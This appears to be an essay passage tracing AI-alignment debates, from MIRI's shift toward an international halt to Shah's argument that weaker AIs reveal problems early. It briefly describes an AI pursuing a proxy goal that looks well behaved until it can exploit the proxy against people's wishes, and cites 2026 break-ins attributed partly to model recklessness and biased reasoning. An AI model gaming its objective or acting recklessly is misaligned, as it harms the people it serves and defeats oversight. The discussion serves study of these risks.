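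### From theorems to a treaty

MIRI, where the search for guarantees began, has largely stopped looking for them. In 2013 it was running workshops to attract mathematicians to problems such as those raised by Löb's theorem, but even then it did not plan to rely on proofs alone. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, compared the aim to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware to guard against cosmic rays. A superintelligence would need much more of all three.

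At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that a research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a 2022 essay Yudkowsky wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment. He would settle for an AI that could do one decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought nobody was on course to achieve even that. In January 2024 MIRI said it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. It called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people until researchers understand such systems much better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

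MIRI changed its plan because it judged that guarantees would not arrive in time, which doesn't show that they are impossible. The change gives further reason to treat Shah's two claims separately, because Yudkowsky now predicts catastrophe from current methods without holding that only a proof could prevent it.

Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, already took the opposing view in 2013. Amodei doubted that a vision system nobody could interpret would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Steinhardt didn't think safety had to be built in from the start. He argued that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. He also disliked the comparison with a robot on Mars, because such a robot benefits from a very restricted environment.

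Shah's own reason for optimism in 2019 was that before an AI could cause a catastrophe, weaker ones would do less serious damage for the same underlying reason, and people would notice, understand the cause and fix it. The main reply was that some problems might appear only in very capable systems. An AI that pursues a rough substitute for what people want can look well behaved until it is clever enough to find ways of satisfying the substitute without giving people what they want. Shah answered that a system built by learning would first have to learn that working against people is to its advantage, and that developers could notice this.

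The break-ins of 2026 are a partial test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, which it says Anthropic had already described in documents about earlier models. So the warning came first and people noticed it, as Shah expected, but they didn't fix the problem in time to prevent the break-ins. Newer models did better in the replica exercise, which suggests that the fixes may be working, though a replica of a well-known failure is the easiest test to prepare for.

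People who are pleased with current models can still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human, but is still very worried about future systems.

Shah conceded that his argument could not give anyone more than 99 per cent confidence. He didn't think this mattered much for his own work, because he expected companies to release powerful AI with less confidence than they should have, whatever he did. The remaining 1 per cent would matter a great deal to anyone who could decide whether to release it. If flights were 99 per cent reliable, about 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 that airlines operate each day would crash.
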